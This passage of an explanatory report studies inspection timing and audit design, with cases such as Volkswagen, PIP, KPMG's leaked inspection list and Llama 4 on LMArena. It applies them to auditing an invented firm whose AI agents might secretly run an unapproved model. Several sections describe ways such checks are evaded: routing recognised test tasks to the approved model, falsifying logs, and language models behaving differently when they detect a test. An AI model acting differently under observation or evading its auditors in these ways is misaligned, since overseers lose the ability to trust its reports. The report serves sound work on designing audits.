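A car's software could also detect the European road test, because manufacturers know the test's rules and the car has to carry the instruments. The ICCT also used remote sensing, in which roadside equipment measures the exhaust of passing cars. This gives the software almost nothing to detect, but it measures each car for only a moment.

### PIP's hidden silicone

PIP had approval to sell breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel, but for about a decade it filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

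In the EU, manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices pay a private certifier, called a notified body, to assess them. The French breast implant maker PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland, which examined its quality system and announced visits in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that he had ordered employees to hide evidence of the unapproved gel in its implants before the inspectors came. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent implant ruptures. A court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

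TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law in force at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to act if there were signs that a device might break the rules, and PIP's preparations were meant to remove those signs.

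By then the EU had begun to change the system. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) advised notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every third year, and more often for high-risk devices or suspect manufacturers. It said at least two auditors should spend at least a day on site and check a recently made device, preferably one taken from the production line. Several of its provisions would have addressed PIP's methods, though it does not mention PIP.

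Auditors can compare the amount of approved raw material a factory has bought with the number of finished products. If a factory has sold 10,000 implants but bought enough approved gel for only 2,000, the rest must contain something else. Hiding containers does not affect this calculation, so the check works even during an announced visit. It depends on genuine purchase records, so after Wirecard's forgeries, a careful auditor would also ask the gel supplier for its sales figures.

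An auditor who needs a visa may have to ask the manufacturer for an invitation, which would reveal a surprise visit in advance. The Commission's recommendation therefore suggests that the contract include an invitation with the dates left blank. It also suggests that manufacturers report when they will not be making the device, so that auditors don't arrive at an idle factory.

The Commission's recommendation created no new legal obligations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, made unannounced audits compulsory and took effect in May 2021. Its Annex IX states that the notified body "shall randomly perform at least once every five years unannounced audits" at the manufacturer's site. This minimum is lower than the Commission had recommended, although ordinary audits must still take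 place at least once a year. The notified body must plan the unannounced audits and not disclose the plan to the manufacturer.

During these audits, the notified body must test samples from the factory, the market or both. In its regular surveillance of the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare material and product quantities. If a sample differs from the approved design, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

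The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would replace five-yearly certificate renewals with periodic reviews that depend on a device's risk.

The remedies for Volkswagen and PIP worked on different conditions:

| Remedy | Condition it removes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test with a random speed schedule | Recognizing the test, but only in part | The software detects the dynamometer in another way |
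| Road test with portable instruments | Recognizing the test, in Volkswagen's case | The software is written to detect the new test |
| Unannounced factory audit | Switching in time | The manufacturer keeps the unapproved material at another site |
| Comparing materials with finished products | Keeping the other version out of scope | The purchase records are false |
| Samples bought on the market | Recognizing the check and switching in time | The sample misses the affected products |

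### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

An AI developer can also present one model for testing and release another. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone could download. Meta advertised a score that put Maverick second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But the score came from a different, experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation.

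Meta did call the LMArena entry an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, but many readers missed this. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one also performed well on LMArena. It denied a separate rumor that it had trained its models on benchmark questions.

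LMArena is a public popularity ranking, and its operators had not committed to auditing Meta. Meta also disclosed the difference, though briefly, so the case is weaker evidence of deception than Volkswagen's or PIP's. It does show how easily people can mistake one version's result for another's. Meta chose which model to submit, so it did not need to detect a test or switch models during one.

LMArena could settle the matter by testing the model the public had downloaded, much as a notified body can buy an implant on the market. An auditor of an AI workforce usually can't do this, because the operator doesn't release the model its agents run on.

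### Detecting a second AI configuration

PIP's employees needed notice of an inspection because they had to clear away containers and paperwork. Like Volkswagen, the invented firm needs no notice if its router can recognize the inspector's tasks, so a secret date alone gives the auditor little protection.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a company that sells access to a language model could save money by secretly answering customers with a cheaper one. If the company recognized an auditor's questions, for example because they came from a well-known test set, it could answer those with the advertised model. Cai and colleagues analyze this as a possible attack and do not report catching a company doing it.

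An auditor of the invented firm would have to consider more than the wording of the questions. Software could recognize a test task because it came through a special auditor account, or because it requested maintenance on a pump that isn't in the firm's equipment records. Sending new tasks through the channels that customers and employees already use would be safer. To check the disguise, the auditor could mix the test tasks with ordinary ones and ask someone who knows the business, but not the test, to separate them. If that person succeeds, software might too. Even if they fail, the auditor can't be certain the disguise works, since software may use technical details that a person would not see.

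Language models sometimes recognize tests and behave differently during them. This can happen even when an honest operator runs the approved configuration throughout, so an auditor has to investigate it separately from whether the operator substituted another system.

An auditor could get around the disguise by examining completed work. At the end of a quarter, the auditor could choose records from the past three months, when it would be too late for the firm to change which model had done each task. This resembles taking an implant from the market, except that the implant's gel can be tested, while a maintenance record may contain nothing that reliably identifies the model that wrote it. The firm could also have altered the records. Statistical tests on the text can provide limited evidence.

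The auditor could adapt the comparison of gel and implants to find work outside the audit's scope. Suppose customers' records show that the firm's agents completed 200,000 tasks in a month, but logs from the approved configuration account for only 190,000. The auditor would then ask what completed the other 10,000 tasks. Computing bills could also help. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the information auditors should be able to see. They also want audits to cover AI systems that a company uses only internally, where no customer could notice a substitution.

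The comparison is less exact for agents than for implants. A manufacturer knows how much gel goes into each implant, but one agent may call its model twice to complete a task and another may call it 50 times. Agents also repeat failed tasks. These variations could hide a 5% difference in computing bills, so the auditor would do better to match each task to its log entries. The list of tasks would have to come from customers or another source outside the firm, because the firm could leave the same 10,000 tasks out of its own list.

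## When does surprise deter cheating, and how many checks are enough?

Matching tasks to log entries can reveal a substitution after the invented firm has made it. An auditor may be able to prevent one by inspecting often enough that the firm expects to lose money by cheating. The frequency required depends on the gain from cheating, the penalty, and whether the firm can predict inspections.

### The expected cost of a day's cheating

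Suppose the firm gains g dollars for every day it uses the retrained copy. On any given day, an inspector arrives with probability q. If the firm is cheating that day, the inspector detects it with probability d, and the firm pays a penalty F. A day of cheating then carries an expected penalty of q × d × F, so the firm does better to comply if

q × d × F ≥ g

Suppose cheating gains a firm $10,000 a day, the penalty is $5 million and an inspection has a 0.8 chance of detecting the cheating. To deter cheating, the daily chance of inspection must be at least 0.0025, or about 0.9 inspections a year. At that rate, a firm that cheated every day would last 500 days on average before an inspector caught it. By then it would have gained $5 million, the same amount as the penalty. A large penalty can therefore deter cheating even if the firm would have a 48% chance of going a whole year undetected.

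If the firm instead hears about each visit in advance and restores the approved configuration, the chance of detection falls to 0.05. To deter cheating, the daily chance of inspection must then rise to 0.04, or about 15 inspections a year, because it takes 16 announced visits to deter as much as one secret visit.

The calculation assumes that the firm cares only about its average gain. A cautious manager would stop cheating at a lower rate of inspection. It also assumes that the firm knows q and d, that q is the same every day whatever happened the day before, and that an inspector can detect only cheating in progress. If the firm could not alter its old records, advance notice would help it less, because restoring the approved model would not remove the evidence of last month's cheating.

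The least realistic assumption may be that the firm pays the penalty in full. A fine on Wirecard after its collapse would have fallen mainly on its creditors. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, point out that a firm can shut down, which limits how much an inspector can make it lose. In their model, if that limit is too low compared with the cost of complying, no inspection schedule works, even if the inspector can always see whether the firm complies. In the example here, a firm that could lose only $1 million before shutting down would need about 4.6 inspections a year. If it could lose less than $12,500, daily inspections would not be enough.

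Managers may also expect to escape the penalty through a settlement or an appeal. If they think they have a 50% chance of escaping it, deterring them takes twice as many inspections, about 1.8 a year. A manager who expects to collect a bonus and leave before anyone discovers the cheating may ignore the firm's penalty.

### How many tasks to test

The chance that a visit detects cheating depends on how many tasks the inspector tests and how much of the work the altered model does. Let f be the altered model's share. A randomly chosen task misses it with probability 1 − f, and k independent choices all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

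1 − (1 − f)^k

For the invented firm, where f is 5%, 12 checks have a 46% chance of finding the retrained copy and 59 checks have a 95% chance. A check here means one tested task, so a single visit can include many. If the firm cuts f to 1%, the inspector needs 299 checks for a 95% chance.

| Share of work done by the altered model | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
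|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The total number of tasks hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. If the firm ran 50 of its 1,000 agents entirely on the retrained copy, an inspector who picked agents at random without repeats would need to open 57 instead of 59.

A visit would have to test 32 tasks to reach the earlier example's 0.8 chance of detection when f is 5%, and 161 when f is 1%. Dilution therefore makes the firm harder to catch, but it may also reduce the firm's gain. If all the altered tasks were equally valuable, cutting the share from 5% to 1% would reduce the gain from $10,000 a day to $2,000. A 32-task visit would still have about a 28% chance of detection, and about 0.53 such visits a year would be enough to deter the firm. But the firm chooses which tasks to alter, and if the most valuable 1% brought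 in $9,000 of the $10,000, deterrence would take about 2.4 such visits a year.

An inspector can also choose which records to check. Suppose all the altered tasks are in the fifth of the records that somebody might want to falsify, such as overdue safety inspections. The altered model's share of that group is then 25%, and 11 checks there have a 95% chance of finding it, but the inspector will find nothing if they check the wrong group.

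These numbers hold only if the firm cannot foresee or redirect a check. If the router recognizes every test task and sends it to the approved model, 299 checks are no better than 12. If it recognizes nine out of ten, the inspector needs 598 checks for a 95% chance of finding a 5% share. The firm could also keep the altered work off the list the inspector samples from. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a sampling system must allow for someone tampering with the whole set of items to make detection less likely.

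If the test detects the retrained copy only half the time, the auditor needs 119 checks instead of 59, provided that each miss is independent of the others. The misses may not be independent. If the copy answers ordinary requests exactly as the original does, a test made of ordinary requests will miss it every time. The test may also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags the approved model in 1% of checks, an honest firm has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 checks. Tests that identify a model from its answers do make errors, so an auditor would want other evidence, such as the model file itself, before accusing anyone.

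### When the firm can count the visits

Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, and studied a Cold War problem. Under a treaty limiting weapons production or banning nuclear tests, an inspector might be allowed to examine only a fixed number of factory items or seismic events. His analysis helped start the study of inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone with a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how the field spread from arms control to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. *Inspection games in arms control* also covers material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material a plant should have with the amount they measure, much as an auditor can compare PIP's gel with its implants.

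In Dresher's game, the inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. Suppose an inspector makes one surprise visit in 12 months and a firm plans a single violation. A visit in the month of the violation always detects it, and the penalty is b times the reward for getting away with it. If both sides play optimally, the firm's expected gain is 11/(12 + b) of the reward. That is 85% if the penalty equals the reward, 50% if it is ten times as large, and still about 10% if it is a hundred times as large.

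No penalty reduces the firm's gain to zero, because the firm can wait for the visit before breaking the rules. If the visit comes in April, the firm can break them safely in May. If the visit hasn't come by December, the firm knows the visit is due and complies that month, losing the reward but risking no penalty. The inspector's best plan therefore makes a visit more likely in December than in any other month. With a penalty ten times the reward, the probability is 50% for December and about 4.5% for each earlier month.

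The inspector does better by publicly committing to a random schedule, an idea von Stengel takes from a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler. The firm then complies as long as any inspections remain, and cheats once the inspector has used them up. A notified body that treated the EU's minimum of one unannounced audit every five years as a quota would create the same opportunity to cheat, because a manufacturer that had just had its surprise audit could expect several years without another.

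An auditor can remove this opportunity by drawing lots each day to decide whether to visit, so that a visit today does not change the chance of one tomorrow. The auditor then can't know in advance how many visits it will make in a year. At the earlier example's average of 0.9 visits a year, about 40% of years would have none.

### Fixed or random dates

Random inspections are not always the better choice. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes over time, partly by chance. The firm can spend money to make high quality more likely, and it earns more when its reputation is good. The public learns the firm's quality only when a regulator inspects it and publishes the result. The regulator looks for the best inspection schedule that keeps the firm at full effort.

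If the regulator cares only about the firm's incentives, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, but it should use fixed intervals if it mainly wants information.

Random dates help because an inspection influences today's effort less the further away it is. The firm cares less about distant earnings, and its quality may change again before the inspector arrives. Suppose an inspection t years away has a weight of e^(−t), and the firm makes the effort only while the expected weight of the next inspection is at least one half. With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To keep the weight at one half even then, the regulator has to return every 0.69 years, or 1.44 times a year. The weight then rises well above one half as each date approaches, which is more than the regulator needs. Random inspections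 averaging one a year keep the expected weight at exactly one half at all times, with about 30% fewer visits.

When a regulator inspects to gather information, scheduled visits work better than surprise ones. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn little from a second visit. It becomes less certain as time passes, so it does best to wait until there is enough to learn. A regulator that wants both to gather information and to deter cheating may combine scheduled and random inspections. Varas and colleagues describe a "holiday" after each inspection, during which nobody visits. At the end of the holiday, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool for random inspection.

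These results depend on the regulator keeping to its announced policy and the firm caring more about its reputation than about fines. Varas and colleagues expect that direct financial incentives would strengthen the case for fixed dates, because the firm would be less tempted to neglect quality.

Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that whether inspections should come as a surprise also depends on the kind of work. In their model, a worker runs a project until it ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Effort makes breakthroughs more likely and breakdowns less likely. Inspections can reveal past shirking, in which case the inspector ends the project. If effort mainly produces breakthroughs, as in a start-up, the cheapest schedule that prevents shirking has fixed dates. If it mainly prevents breakdowns, as when a bank manages its risks, and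 inspections reliably reveal shirking, the inspector should come at random.

Suppose an inspector can either visit in month 6 or toss a coin to choose between month 1 and month 11, which gives the same average date. Suppose also that the job is maintenance, and that neglecting it creates a 20% chance each month of a breakdown that ends the job. A worker who neglects it has a 26% chance of still having the job in month 6. Under the coin toss, the chance of still having it when the inspector comes averages 44%, mostly because the visit may come early. The coin toss therefore deters neglect more strongly. It costs the inspector no more, because an honest worker's project is still running on either date.

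In a start-up, the honest worker's project is more likely to end early because it can succeed. If success has a 20% chance each month, the inspector has to pay for a visit to an honest worker 26% of the time with the fixed date and 44% of the time with the coin toss. A shirker's project never succeeds, so the shirker faces the inspector either way, and the coin toss raises the inspector's costs without making shirking riskier.

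The coin toss is only an illustration, because a worker who saw no inspector in month 1 could safely shirk until shortly before month 11. A constant chance of inspection avoids this. If evidence of shirking builds up slowly, Ball and Knoepfle find that the inspector should wait longer between visits, because a second visit soon after the first would probably find nothing new. The best schedule may then be periodic even for maintenance, or may combine a fixed gap with random visits after it.

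Keeping safeguards in place is more like maintenance than innovation, because the approved configuration is meant to prevent falsified records and other harm and produces no breakthrough for the auditor to wait for. The auditor also mainly wants to influence the firm's behavior between visits, which calls for random checks in the model of Varas and colleagues. A scheduled review suits questions such as whether an honest firm's agents misread unusual maintenance requests, where the auditor wants information that the firm has little reason to hide.

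Breakdowns are public in Ball and Knoepfle's maintenance model, but a false safety record may go unnoticed for years, which weakens their main reason for random dates. Another of their reasons fits the invented firm better. In an extension of the model, the evidence of shirking can disappear once the worker returns to work. If it disappears quickly, the worker can prepare just before a known inspection date, so random inspections become the better choice. This applies to the invented firm because it can reload the approved model in minutes.

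### Who checks that the inspector comes?

A random schedule deters cheating only if the firm believes the auditor will follow it. Inspections cost money, so an auditor who expects the firm to comply has a reason to skip one. The firm would notice a skipped inspection on a fixed schedule, but on a random schedule the auditor could say that the day had not been drawn.

Wagner and Knoepfle find that an inspector who can't commit to a schedule gains nothing by making it random. Such an inspector does best by visiting at regular intervals, which costs more than committing to a random schedule. Part of the extra cost comes from firms that fall out of compliance by accident. If they know the next inspection date, they may hide the problem and hope to fix it in time, so the inspector must also give them a reason to report it. In the model, a firm that reports a problem early pays a smaller penalty.

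Wagner and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random inspection credible. The first is to separate planning from execution. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or BaFin, the federal financial regulator, schedules the audits, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, carries them out, so the body that decides on an audit saves nothing by cancelling it. The second is to inspect a fixed proportion of a large group of firms and publish the results. Each firm can then see that inspections are continuing but can't predict when it will be inspected. This is much harder in an industry with only a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing. If there are many operators of AI workforces, this method might suit them better than the few companies that develop the leading models.

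An auditor with many operators to check will also want to concentrate on the ones that look suspicious. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) cites an account of how New York City did this with buildings that landlords had illegally divided into smaller homes. When inspectors followed up the complaints that seemed most serious, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of cases. After analysts combined city data to predict where the worst buildings were, the figure rose to more than 70%.

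A higher hit rate does not necessarily mean less cheating. In the model by Che and colleagues, the risk of violations changes over time, and the inspector learns about it only by inspecting. An inspector who stops checking whenever things look safe gets no warning when the risk returns, and in the long run does no better than one who ignores the data. The inspector does better by continuing to check at a reduced rate even when a violation seems unlikely. An auditor of AI workforces would therefore keep visiting operators with clean records.

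The advantage also disappears if firms can see the same detection data as the inspector, because they can work out when the inspector is likely to relax. This conflicts with Wagner and Knoepfle's advice to publish inspection results. An auditor might compromise by publishing the number of visits immediately and the findings later, although neither paper tests that arrangement.

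## What do organizations do when they can predict an inspection?

Models of random inspection assume that firms work out when a visit is likely and comply less when it isn't. This is hard to check because most compliance records come from the inspections themselves, so researchers need a second source that covers the days when no inspector came. They have used satellite readings for air pollution in the United States and payroll records for nursing homes.

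### Behavior with and without an inspector

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits on particles in outdoor air and uses a network of monitoring sites to judge whether each county meets them. Most monitors draw air through a filter that someone has to collect and take to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites run only every sixth day. It publishes the next year's dates on its website, so anyone can look up when a monitor will be running.

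In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used NASA satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that monitored the air once every six days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, and its instruments estimate the amount of particles in the air from their effect on sunlight. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days hardly differed from one another.

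Zou then checked for the same gap where nobody had a reason to create one. There was none around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the six-day calendar but had no legal limit attached. At 490 six-day sites that closed, the gap was 2.1% before the closure and disappeared afterward. Pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run and changed little on other days. Polluters near the open sites had therefore probably cut back on monitored days without making up for it on the rest.

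This gap is an average, and it varied widely with a county's particle level in the previous month. The gap exceeded 7% when that level had been above the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when the level had been far below the limit.

The satellite could show that the air was cleaner on certain days, but not who was responsible. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways, so local governments have a strong interest in low readings. They also see last month's results, which factories usually don't. Many local agencies issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. In records covering 346 areas, Zou found that a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The monitoring schedule seems to have influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, and issuing a warning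 is legal.

Nursing homes know less about when inspectors will come. State inspectors must visit each home without notice at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% of visits came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A manager can't know the day, but can be fairly sure that no routine inspection will come in the first 35 weeks after the last one.

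Nursing homes have to report their employees' daily hours from payroll records. Gandhi and colleagues combined these hours with measures of care, such as how many residents received antipsychotic drugs, into an index of each home's effort. They got data on deaths from Medicare, the federal health insurance program that covers almost all residents.

Homes' effort jumped in the week of an inspection, then declined for about 20 weeks, during which inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its faults. It stayed low through the middle of the cycle and rose again as the next inspection became likely. Residents' chances of survival followed the same pattern. Across the cycle, a one standard deviation increase in effort (a measure of how much a home's effort normally varies) was associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

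Gandhi and colleagues checked whether homes were admitting healthier people at certain times and found no detectable change in residents' life expectancy on arrival. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles raised their effort sooner, as expected if they were responding to the approaching visit. For-profit homes responded more strongly than non-profit ones.

No comparable daily records exist for restaurant kitchens. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) instead compares surprise inspections with ones that staff could anticipate. Inspectors in Los Angeles County arrive unannounced, but several kitchens may share a hotel, grocery store or food court. If an inspector visits more than one of them on the same day, staff in the later kitchens may hear that the inspector is in the building.

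Makofske used 9,545 inspections of 1,913 establishments to compare each establishment's results across its own inspections. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, on days when an establishment was the only one inspected in its building than on days when others there were inspected too. That is about one extra violation for every four inspections and one extra serious violation for every 36.

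Makofske considers the estimate a lower bound because the first kitchen an inspector enters gets no warning even on a shared day, and the records don't show which kitchen was first. However, an inspector with several kitchens to visit may look less closely at each, which would bias the estimate in the other direction. The data don't cover hygiene on days without an inspection, when it could be worse still.

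### The gain from less predictable dates

Gandhi and colleagues estimated what random inspection dates would achieve in nursing homes by building a model of how homes choose their effort and fitting it to the homes' past behavior. In the model, current inspections save 886 lives a year compared with no inspections. Making a visit equally likely every week, without changing the number of inspections, would save another 92 lives a year, or 10% more. Increasing the number of inspections by 10% on the current schedule would have about the same effect. Announcing exact dates would lose about 115 lives a year.

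The gain arises because homes put in noticeably more effort when the weekly chance of an inspection rises from almost nothing to a few percent, but further increases add less and less. A steady chance of about 2% a week therefore produces more effort on average than a long quiet period followed by a few weeks of high risk.

Random dates would also leave some homes unvisited for longer, and regulators and families use inspection results to judge which homes are good. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the regulator would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. Varas and colleagues described this conflict between deterrence and information in theory. For nursing homes, the loss of information looks small next to the gain from deterrence.

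The estimates come from simulations and hold only if the link between effort and survival is causal. Fully random dates would also conflict with the present rules, which allow at most 15 months between visits. If visits came every 53 weeks on average, with an equal chance each week, about 29% of gaps would exceed that limit. A regulator could stay within the limit by visiting every home about to reach it, but those homes would then know an inspector was coming.

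Monitoring more often also leaves fewer days when organizations know they are unwatched. Around air monitors that ran every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% between pollution on monitored and unmonitored days, too small to distinguish from zero. He cautions that the schedule still mattered at some of these sites, because he found a significant response at those far from any daily monitor.

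According to EPA figures from 1993, monitoring a site every day cost about $41,000 a year, roughly twice the $21,000 cost of monitoring it every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily monitoring would have added about $12 million a year to the network's $48 million cost.

The EPA could have chosen random days instead, but it wanted to avoid the administrative cost. Random dates would also have been hard to keep secret. Someone has to prepare the filter before each sampling day, and the EPA sends the dates to the states, whose agencies face penalties if readings are too high.

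### A leaked list of inspections

KPMG's American member firm obtained a secret inspection list from people at its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Each year the PCAOB selects some of a firm's audits, examines the files and reports any deficiencies. It keeps the selection confidential until it notifies the firm.

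In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who had worked on its inspections. He brought confidential documents, including that year's list of planned inspections, and his new superiors asked him for the list. KPMG later admitted these facts in a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

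KPMG got the 2015 list too late to change the files, because it had already locked nearly all of them. But in March 2016, a PCAOB employee who was angry about missing a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its opinions on their accounts, but it was still within the 45 days that professional rules allowed for assembling the final files.

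KPMG staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and proposed changes to the teams responsible. To hide the reason, a partner told the teams that the review was a routine part of a program covering 35 banks.

In that year's inspection results, the PCAOB did not criticize KPMG's work on banks' general reserves for bad loans, which it had often criticized before. It singled out two of the audits as unusually good and wanted to learn why. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the loan reserve work on six. The replacement banks may have differed from the original ones, but the contrast suggests that KPMG's work had improved much less than the first results implied.

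In February 2017, the same PCAOB employee passed on a list of 47 planned inspections. This time many of the audits were still in progress, so KPMG had far more opportunity to improve the files. One partner who received a warning about her audit suspected that the firm had confidential information. KPMG's management learned of her concern and reported the matter to the PCAOB.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG to pay $50m fine for using stolen watchdog data*. Prosecutors also charged six people and obtained convictions. In 2022, however, a federal appeals court decided in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. Judges then vacated four of the convictions and prosecutors dropped the other two cases, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports.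 An auditor would therefore be unwise to rely on criminal law to keep a schedule secret.

An auditor can make a leak less useful by choosing targets late. A leaked list of the whole year's targets, prepared in January, stays useful for months, but if the auditor draws the target on the morning of a visit, an insider has only hours to pass on the result. Inspectors would have to be ready to visit any site that might be drawn, which costs more than planning visits in advance.

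Files could also be secured against changes by the firm before anyone chooses which to inspect. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report. The invented firm could send its auditor a copy of its agents' logs every evening, and the auditor could later choose which days to examine. If that choice leaked, the firm could no longer rewrite the logs for those days, though it could still have falsified them before sending them.

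KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would select, and gave the consultant the leaked criteria. A method that always picks the riskiest-looking cases can be predictable even without a leak, because the inspected firm can often see the same warning signs. Choosing some targets purely at random would make part of the selection impossible to predict.

### Hospitals where surprise made no difference

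The best randomized evidence shows no benefit from surprise. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 23 Danish public hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a management meeting and expected inspectors to spend the two days before it on the wards. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

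Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators, including whether staff identified patients correctly and followed safe procedures for surgery. Across 16,202 measurements, they judged that the standard was fully met 96.5% of the time in hospitals with announced visits and 96.0% of the time in those with surprise visits. In the main analysis, the surprise group did 0.6 percentage points worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected surprise visits to find about five percentage points more non-compliance, but the 95% confidence interval, which ran from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better, excluded a difference that large.

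One explanation is that the hospitals had little to gain from preparing. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation. Managers who expected a visit could therefore have left everything as it was, and inspectors would then have seen ordinary practice in both groups. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumors of this strategy but could not confirm them. In Los Angeles, by contrast, most food businesses must post the letter grade from their latest inspection in their window.

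The hospitals in the surprise group were expecting a visit about three months later, so some may already have begun to prepare.

The hospitals may also have had few problems to hide. Denmark monitors its hospitals closely, and if staff nearly always follow the rules, announced and surprise visits will both find that they do. Many hospital standards also depend on training and habits that take months to establish, so a hospital can't create them in the week before a visit and is unlikely to abandon them the week after. Surprise matters most when an organization has a reason to cheat and can change its behavior within the notice it gets.

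Other evidence on hospitals is sparse. Ehlers and colleagues cite an Australian pilot study which indicated that more organizations would fail with only short notice. Australia has required short-notice assessments of all its hospitals since July 2023. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) gives 48 hours as a typical example of short notice. It describes hospitals putting their most compliant staff on duty for announced visits and arranging the timetable to keep assessors away from weak areas. A manager could still change the duty roster in 48 hours, though retraining the staff would take longer. Scanlan and colleagues found little research on whether short notice improves care, and their study of two Queensland hospitals was still collecting data in April 2026.

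### How quickly an AI operator can prepare

Nursing homes cannot raise their effort overnight, because they have to recruit staff, pay overtime or bring in contract workers. The model by Gandhi and colleagues reproduces the gradual rise in effort only if rapid change has high costs. Residents benefit from the gradual rise, because a home that expects an inspection soon has to start improving weeks before it comes.

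The hypothetical firm can reload the approved model in minutes, so it has no reason to start complying early. If the auditor announced the exact date of a visit, the firm would comply for only that day.

An unannounced visit can still fail to deter cheating if the firm can guess the season. In the earlier example with a $5 million penalty, deterring the firm required about a 1.7% chance of inspection each week. One visit a year on a random date gives about 1.9%, which is enough.

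Suppose the auditor's visits followed the nursing-home pattern. The chance of a visit would be close to zero for the first 35 weeks after the previous one, then average at least 3.7% a week between weeks 40 and 60. The firm could use the retrained copy for most of the first 35 weeks and the approved configuration after that. The auditor would make about as many visits as before but deter cheating for only part of the year. Follow-up visits on random dates during the first 35 weeks would help deter cheating then too.

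An announced audit still suits the parts of an AI workforce that change slowly, such as the training of the people who review the agents' work. To verify that the agents run in their approved configuration, the auditor needs evidence from days the firm did not expect anyone to check.

An auditor could try to repeat Zou's comparison with records from outside the firm, for example by asking a cloud provider how much computing power the agents used per task on inspection days and on other days. A difference would be a reason to investigate. But Zou could detect a gap of 1.6% only because he had 13 years of readings from more than a thousand sites. A single firm with a few visits a year would have too few inspection days to distinguish a small difference from ordinary variation. An auditor who pooled records from many operators might learn that they behave differently as a group during inspections,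 but could not tell which of them had switched models.

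## Can continuous monitoring be gamed as well?

An auditor who collected evidence every day would not need to know which days the invented firm expected an audit. Accountants call this continuous auditing. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), by Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper, describes an early version based on a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Every day, software drew data from the computer systems under audit and checked it against rules auditors had written. When something broke a rule, the software raised an alarm and an auditor investigated.

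A rule for a billing system might require that calls billed plus calls rejected equal calls made. A rule for the invented firm could require every log entry to name the approved model and filter settings.

Continuous monitoring improves most on an annual sample when an event is brief. Suppose the firm's agents complete 2.4 million tasks a year, and somebody switches off a safety filter for one night, affecting 300 tasks. An auditor who samples 59 tasks at the end of the year has less than a 1% chance of picking any of the 300. Software that checks every log entry would flag all of them the next morning.

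The auditor still has to trust that the data feed is complete and accurate. If the firm's router logs the retrained copy's work under the approved model's name, every entry passes. Company records rarely show how often this happens, so the best evidence again comes from air pollution.

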